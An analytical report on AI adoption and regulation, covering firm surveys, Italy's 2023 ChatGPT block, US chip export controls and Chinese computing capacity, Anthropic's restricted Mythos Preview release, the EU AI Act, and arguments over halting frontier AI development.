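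| Reason for not using AI | North Carolina firms with no plans to use it | EU firms that had considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable or not useful | 63% | 18% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% | – |
| Lack of skilled staff or expertise | 6% | 70% |
| Privacy, security or data protection | 22% | 53% |
| Unclear legal consequences | – | 54% |
| Cost | 7% | – |

European firms cite legal obstacles and American firms cite irrelevance mostly because the two surveys asked different sets of firms. The European column includes only firms that had considered AI, so it leaves out those that never did because they thought it irrelevant. Such firms dominate the American column. BCCI reports that only 11.1% of EU firms had considered AI. Since 20% were already using it, that figure must count only non-users, which leaves about 69% of firms that had neither used AI nor considered it.

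Legal uncertainty therefore affected 54% of 11.1%, or about 6% of all firms. If all of these firms had started using AI once the law became clear, the share of users would have risen from 20% to 26%. The true increase would have been smaller, because many of them also lacked expertise. Some of the other 69% may never have considered AI because they had heard that European rules were strict, and the 6% does not include them.

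The law also can't explain why use varies so much within the EU. The same data protection regulation applies in Denmark, where 42% of firms used AI, and in Greece, where 9% did. European firms also don't clearly lag behind American ones. Finance Connect reports a 2025 European Investment Bank survey in which 37% of EU firms and 36% of US firms used generative AI. The survey covered only 800 American companies and didn't measure how intensively firms used the technology, but a large effect of European law on basic adoption should have been visible.

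Firms complain about legal uncertainty rather than prohibition, so they resemble the investors who wrongly believed that England had outlawed sawmills. A clear official statement might help some of them as much as a change in the law. Euronews (2026) reports that EU policymakers are trying to simplify AI and data protection rules and remove overlaps. If legal doubt is an important limit, simpler rules should increase AI use faster among firms that cited it than among those that cited only a lack of expertise.

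### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Citing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check whether users were old enough. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after giving users more information about their data and a way to object to its use in training, and adding an age check.

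The block came suddenly and applied to one country, so it is close to a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block, then recovered while the block was still in force. Internet searches and network data also showed a rise in the use of tools for bypassing such restrictions.

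A fall of 50% is too large to take at face value. ChatGPT was only four months old, and for average output to halve, either half the programmers had to stop working or all of them had to lose half their output. Some may have spent those two days trying to regain access to ChatGPT. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky examined over 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

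The two papers agree that the block did not cause a large and lasting loss of output. This may be because programmers evaded the block, went back to their old methods or switched to another AI tool, since the order covered only ChatGPT. The data on evasion cover the whole country, so they do not show whether the programmers whose output recovered were among those who got round the block. As with the banned soybeans in Brazil, people used the technology even though they had no official access to it. The block was easier to evade than most seed bans because users did not have to smuggle anything or wait for a growing season.

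The four-week ban was too short to show what a permanent one would do. Law-abiding companies would not build their work around a tool that their staff could reach only by evading a block, even if individuals kept using it. The Garante continued its investigation after OpenAI restored access, and in December 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. Italians could use ChatGPT throughout this later stage, so the dispute by then was about how OpenAI handled data.

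### Prohibition, permission and encouragement

The Danish figures for late 2024 allow a rough comparison of what different changes might achieve in office jobs. About 6% of employers prohibited chatbots. If none of their workers had ever used one at work, and lifting the prohibition raised that share to the 41% found in workplaces without any initiative, overall use would rise by

0.06 × 41 ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

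About 57% of employers did not encourage chatbots. If encouragement raised use among their workers from 41% to 76%, the overall increase would be

0.57 × 35 ≈ 20 percentage points.

The second figure is probably too high, because some of these employers already provided training or a company chatbot, and because employers may encourage chatbots where workers already use them. But if encouragement caused only a quarter of the difference, it would still add twice as much as lifting the prohibitions. The comparison might have come out differently in 2023, because many more workers complained of restrictions then.

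By comparison, clearing up legal doubts in the EU could add at most about six percentage points to the share of firms using AI, unless the law also deters firms that have never considered it. In the Danish occupations, lack of awareness no longer limited adoption by the end of 2023, because nearly everyone had heard of ChatGPT and non-users were as hopeful about it as users. But many small American firms may still not know how to apply it to their own work.

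Encouragement has a limited effect, however. In Danish workplaces that offered encouragement, training and a company chatbot, 72% of workers still did not use a chatbot every day. Since they had both permission and training, the most likely remaining explanation is Evans's, that they had little for a chatbot to do on an ordinary day in 2024. Models have since become able to complete whole projects instead of drafting paragraphs. If daily use in those workplaces has hardly risen, better models alone are not enough, and adoption is more likely to be limited by the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

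## Frontier AI: chip controls, withheld models and proposals to halt development

Building the most capable AI models requires good training methods, data, skilled staff and very large numbers of specialised chips. American law restricts who can get the chips but sets no general limit on how capable a model may be. The law could therefore slow AI development greatly in China while hardly affecting it in the United States. The progress of Chinese developers is the best available evidence of the restriction's effect.

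### How the chip controls work

Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, requires licences for these exports and has extended the rules several times.

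The US government nearly restricted exports of AI models as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered exports of some models' parameters. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to end this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The owner of a data centre also needs one if it takes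 on such customers later. Owners that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media use to recommend products and posts. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the buyer is an American company.

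Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that researchers use as a yardstick, performs about 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

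The largest data centres hold the equivalent of more than a million chips, so a Chinese company can hardly train a frontier model abroad without exceeding this threshold.

The US government had meanwhile allowed some direct sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. But in July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

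This was partly because China also restricted the purchases. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that month that Beijing might let companies buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under import licences granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The binding limit on H200 purchases in mid-2026 was therefore probably Chinese law rather than American law.

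On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts sales before the halt at $2.4 billion. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. If each chip cost about $30,000, the sales amounted to some 80,000 chips.

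### Two years behind in data centres, three months behind in models

Eighty thousand H200s would have roughly matched the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that capacity for the research group Epoch AI at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips the buildings held.

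Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The uncertainty about Horinger's capacity alone means the share could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) forecasts that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a cumulative cost of about $13 billion.

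The largest data centre in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then. At that rate a 14-fold lead takes

7 × log₂ 14 ≈ 27 months

to build up. By the size of its largest sites, China is therefore a little over two years behind.

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than that. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, with the best models that companies sell access to. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best score by 3 December was 368, from Claude Fable 5.2.

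This measure of the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. It stood at 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, using its own index, calculates an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached these scores sooner with models they had not released. The true lag is therefore probably longer than three months, but none of these estimates is close to 27 months.

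The two estimates describe different things, so they don't show that know-how matters more than computing power. Horinger belongs to Huawei, and nothing indicates that Moonshot trained Kimi there or that Anthropic trained Claude at Colossus 2. Companies also use most of their chips for things other than training their best model, such as answering customers and running experiments that fail. A follower can skip many of those experiments because it knows what has worked and can read the published methods.

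We can roughly check whether better methods alone could close the gap. Suppose that researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so that the computing power needed to reach a given score falls to a third every year. Over three months it then falls by a factor of

3^(3/12) ≈ 1.3.

A company three months behind would need about three-quarters of the leader's computing power to reach the same score, far more than 7%. Improvements in known methods therefore explain only a small part of the difference. Either the leaders must have used much less than all of Colossus 2 for a single model, or the followers must have had special shortcuts or far more computing power than Horinger alone provides.

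### Rented chips, smuggled chips and copied answers

Renting from cloud providers is probably Chinese companies' largest source of extra computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents this way, a wide range that reflects how little people outside the industry know. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, gives about 1 million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

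| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Threshold in the November 2026 rule | about 760 |
| Horinger | 81,000 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million |
| Rented by Chinese companies in 2026, ServerNews | about 1 million |
| Available to Chinese companies through the cloud, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | 670,000 to 9 million |

Even the lowest estimate of rented computing power is eight times Horinger's capacity. Chinese companies use some of this power to serve customers abroad, and it is spread over many sites, which makes it less useful for a single large training run. Still, Chinese developers clearly have access to more computing power than China's own data centres provide.

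Smugglers have also brought over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that is right, the smuggled chips use almost nine times as much power as Horinger's 170 megawatts. The figure is second-hand and describes an illegal trade, so it deserves less trust than the satellite estimate.

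Some early successes did not require evading the controls. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models mostly on Nvidia H800s and H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time. The United States banned the H800 after it had been on sale for nearly seven months, but buyers kept the chips they already had.

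Evading export controls has also helped China produce its domestic chips. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910Bs by March 2026. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so those chips needed about 2.4 million dies. Most could have come from TSMC, though Huawei may have lost some of the TSMC dies to defects.

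Huawei will find it hard to replace Nvidia's chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor and is also under export control, limits its production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

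The remaining shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It lets a follower copy some of the results of another company's research, and chip controls do not prevent it. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. On this account, Moonshot applied known methods well, with far fewer resources than its American rivals. Outsiders cannot check this because Moonshot has not published all its training data.

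The controls have clearly limited the number of advanced chips in China, although they have not yet kept Chinese models far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. We cannot know whether those chips would have let Chinese developers catch up or would have gone mostly to serving customers.

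The November rule should make the question easier to answer, because it targets the largest source of extra computing power. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business by early December. If rented chips kept Chinese models close, the lag should grow during 2027. It may not grow at once, though, because Chinese developers can train models on the good chips they have at home and use rented chips abroad only to run finished models.

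### Claude Mythos Preview

No law creates such a shortage for American companies, so their decisions to hold a model back are easier to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Only selected organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic wanted defenders to start this work before attackers had a similar model.

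The stated danger was real, but the evidence was stronger for some of the model's capabilities than for others. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

No law required Anthropic to restrict the model. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model. Anthropic's decision counts as restraint in the sense used here, since the company had an obvious commercial reason to sell the model widely, but its motives may have been mixed. A reputation for having a model too powerful to sell is good publicity, and a company whose product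 helped criminals break into a hospital's computers could expect lawsuits and stricter laws.

The general restriction lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was now restricting what most people could do with such a model rather than who could use it.

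Rivals took somewhat longer to catch up. An open-weight model had passed Fable 5 in general ability by 4 November at the latest, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. That was 148 days after Fable 5 came out and about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had already found an open model only two points behind Fable 5 on a different index.

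Hacking is a better comparison because it was the reason for the restriction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). In October Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap between open and closed models at six to seven months. If the gap was the same for the abilities that worried Anthropic, the best open models were then approaching the level of Mythos Preview.

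American competitors moved faster. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, but OpenAI's models had overtaken Mythos Preview within eight months, perhaps much sooner.

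One company's restraint therefore gave defenders a few months to prepare. The delay may help a great deal if they use it to repair widely used software, but little if most organisations install the repairs late. It could not have lasted for years unless OpenAI and Moonshot had shown similar restraint. Anthropic had also announced what the model could do, so its rivals knew that the ability was within reach. The physicists who censored fission research in 1940, by contrast, tried to hide their results.

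### The European Union's duties on developers

The EU's AI Act, the strictest general law on frontier models, also does not require developers to get permission before a release. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must also test for and reduce serious dangers, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

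The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, order it to withdraw a model. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. A developer can therefore train a new model without European approval and sell it elsewhere first.

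The best-known European delays came from laws other than the AI Act. Google postponed its chatbot Bard in the EU in 2023 after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-reading Llama models in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute with regulators was over using Europeans' personal data for training, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not yet apply. Both companies kept developing their models and withheld them only from Europe.

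Release dates show no sign that the AI Act has slowed frontier AI development. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and, by Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, a month after the Commission's powers began. Fable 5.2 followed in November. The first interval was 84 days and the second was less than 91, so releases slowed little, if at all. This is weak evidence, because each release might have come a few weeks sooner without the Act, and one company's schedule depends on many other things.

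The Act has had more effect on what companies publish and test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a voluntary code of practice in 2025 that sets out how to comply, while Meta refused. The three signatories had already promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, so for them the code mostly turned existing practice into a commitment that a regulator can check.

American policy promotes AI development rather than capping capability. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the United States as the global leader in the field and promises to promote American technology abroad. The government wants to keep its rivals behind rather than slow its own companies. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026, apparently on open-weight models, and decided against it.

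### Could ordinary regulation stop AI for good?

Some people want governments to go much further. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the leading companies did not pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

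In a 2023 essay, Matthew Barnett considered what a lasting halt to AI development would require. He later became one of the three founders of Mechanize, who argued that bans only delay technology. Barnett thought that regulation through existing institutions might stop AI research for 50 years. Over a longer period, he expected companies to move to countries with weaker rules, and better methods to eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. An indefinite halt would therefore probably require "a worldwide police state". He did not rule out such a state if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the existing arguments for expecting a catastrophe were too abstract to justify one.

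AI Impacts published Heninger's answer the same year. Heninger points out that regulation has often stifled one industry while the rest of society carried on as before, and that stopping American utilities from building reactors, or doctors from running challenge trials, did not require a police state. Researchers do not simply move abroad when one country restricts them, because innovation depends on a few places with unusual concentrations of skill, money and suppliers. Heninger thinks preventing an invention is much easier than stopping others from copying it afterwards.

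The historical cases are less reassuring than this suggests. Weak demand helped to stop American reactors, and the Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against it, as Heninger acknowledges. But Heninger also makes specific claims about AI, and we can test some of them against events since 2023.

Heninger expected the cost and visibility of computing hardware to make regulation feasible, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. The Horinger site has cost an estimated $6.4 billion, although it has only a fourteenth of the capacity of the largest site. Two researchers could measure it from satellite images. Nvidia's dominance gives a government a single company to regulate. Heninger also predicted that the United States could apply its law abroad, and the November rule does so through ordinary export licences. However, inspectors cannot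 tell from satellite images who is using the chips inside a building. Estimates of China's rented computing power differ by a factor of 13, so inspectors would need access to the providers' records.

Better methods are a harder problem. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today, and that a treaty requires inspection of every site with more than 760. If the computing power needed falls to a third every year, somebody could train the model below the threshold after

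ln(100,000 ÷ 760) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.4 years.

Heninger replies that progress would slow dramatically once money and talent moved to other industries. If efficiency improved by only 20% a year, the threshold would last about 27 years, and at 10% it would last about 51. Governments could also lower the threshold, but they would then have to inspect universities and small companies, which is closer to what Barnett feared. How long ordinary regulation could work depends heavily on how fast research would continue during a halt, and nobody has observed such a halt.

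The number of capable developers has made a halt harder. Maas argued in Verfassungsblog in August 2022 that technologies had been easier to abandon in the past when a single institution was in charge of them, and that AI had no such institution. Control of AI is even more dispersed now. Mozilla's ranking for 1 September 2026 has closed models in the first four places and open-weight models in the next four. By December, Amazon had published an open-weight model that Raschka places about six months behind the frontier.

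Heninger's argument that research does not easily move abroad is also weaker for AI than for vaccines. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but theirs were less effective, which Heninger attributes to the concentration of the best medical research in the West. In AI, the Chinese company Moonshot has a strong team and is only months behind American companies. If they stopped, Moonshot could soon reach their present level, though it might then advance more slowly without anyone to follow. A halt would therefore need at least the American and Chinese governments to agree.

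They would have to give up more than governments gave up in most earlier cases. Maas found that states had more readily abandoned technologies that took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. Frontier AI now earns money at every stage. OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. By comparison, Heninger estimated that replacing American coal power with cheap nuclear power would save about $16 billion a year. Politicians notice revenue, even though it is not the same as benefit to society. In 2023 Heninger could argue that they could not distinguish the economic promises of AI from the hype around other technologies, but that argument is much harder to maintain today.

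A halt to development would not end that revenue at once, however, because companies could keep selling their existing models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that even cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks, so customers would still have useful AI. The loss would be improvements that nobody has seen yet. Developers could also still make some progress, since researchers often find new abilities in finished models, and this would make it harder to define exactly what a treaty forbids.

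Public aversion to AI, the other feature Maas mentions, may be growing, which would favour a halt. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only a tenth were more excited. But many of the concerned also use chatbots, and people who worry about jobs or schoolwork do not necessarily support stopping research. Opposition to nuclear power became effective when it influenced the agencies that license reactors, and no agency yet licenses frontier models.

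Barnett and Heninger disagree less about the next 50 years than about what would follow. Heninger accepts that history offers little evidence about a halt of 1,000 years. But Heninger doubts that a police state would maintain one any better than ordinary laws, because each new generation, or at least its leaders, would have to believe that the halt was worth maintaining. This is a good objection to Barnett's remedy, but it also means that none of the institutions they describe could guarantee an indefinite halt.
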